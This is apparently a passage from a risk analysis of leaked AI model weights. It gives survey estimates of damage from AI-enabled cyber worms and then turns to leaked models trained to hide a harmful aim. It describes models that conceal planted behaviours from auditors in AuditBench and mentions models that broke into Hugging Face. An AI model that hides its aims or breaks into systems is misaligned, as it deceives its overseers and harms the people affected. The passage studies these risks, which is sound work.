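Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) to imagine that AI removed this obstacle. In the scenario, a free model without safeguards lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. The table gives the median answers for 2026.

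| Group | Chance of a worm that costs at least $10 billion | Expected damage from all such worms |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, without this ability | about 12% | $15 billion |
| Experts, with it | 41% | $67 billion |
| Superforecasters, without it | about 5% | $10 billion |
| Superforecasters, with it | 15% | $33 billion |

The difference between the two damage figures, which is what the ability would add, is $52 billion a year by the experts' estimates and $23 billion by the superforecasters'. Both are probably too high. Halstead and Righetti consider the estimates without the ability implausible, because past worms of this kind have cost about $1 billion a year on average. Using their own risk model, they estimate that the ability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

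All of these numbers are imprecise. Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, who disagreed widely, and Halstead and Righetti say their figures are good only to an order of magnitude. They finished collecting answers in January 2026, before Mythos. At that time, the median expert expected AI to reach the scenario's level in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think these forecasts were too cautious.

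The survey also concerns worms in general. Its questions were about people who use AI to write an attack, not about leaked weights, misaligned models or models that copy themselves. It still gives a rough idea of *D* for a stolen model with this ability. If a leak gave attackers the ability five months early, and as many people got the model as would have got a free one, the risk model's range would imply roughly $0.4 billion to $4 billion of added damage. The added damage could be far lower if a single gang kept the model to itself.

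Some respondents worried that skilled attackers would steal a model's weights, remove the safeguards and sell elite exploits as a service. Respondents also considered a policy of giving defenders four months with a model before its public release, but several doubted this was long enough to fix everything. A leak would be worse for defenders because attackers could have the model first.

### A capable model with concealed aims

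The most worrying leak would be a very capable model that researchers had trained to hide a harmful aim. Many people would want to run it because it was better than anything else they could download, and with its aim hidden, they would have no obvious reason to stop. It could also do damage that no operator wanted, so subtracting *B* would make little difference.

Even a small probability would then matter. Suppose such a model could do as much damage as NotPetya, and there was a 1% chance that someone would start it and it would keep running long enough to do so. The expected harm would be $100 million, a thousand times the added harm in the first example.

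A thief would have trouble discovering the model's aim. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator ordinary chat access to the AuditBench models, it identified the hidden behaviour in only 35.5% of runs, even though it knew there was something to find and could make ten guesses. The best extra tool raised this to 58%. Hardly any tool helped on the models the researchers had trained hardest not to reveal their behaviour. The researchers think narrow, deliberately planted behaviours like these may be easier to find than misalignment that developed more diffusely.

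A thief who retrained the model to obey might not remove its aim either. The model could then comply with every request and still pursue that aim when it had an opportunity.

This leak might not be as bad as it sounds. A model that hides its aim has to behave well most of the time, so it might do nothing harmful for months, and by then its operator might have replaced it with a better free model. The aim could also be fairly harmless. Of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench, most would annoy or mislead a user, and none is a plan to seize power.

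*B* may also be larger than it looks. Nobody had deliberately trained the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face to be misaligned. If ordinary models of this ability already do such things, a leak of any of them carries part of the same risk, and deliberate training adds only the rest. Nobody knows how much it adds. It would add the least if a laboratory ran its experiments on a model the public could already download, and AuditBench shows that a good deal of this research can be done that way.
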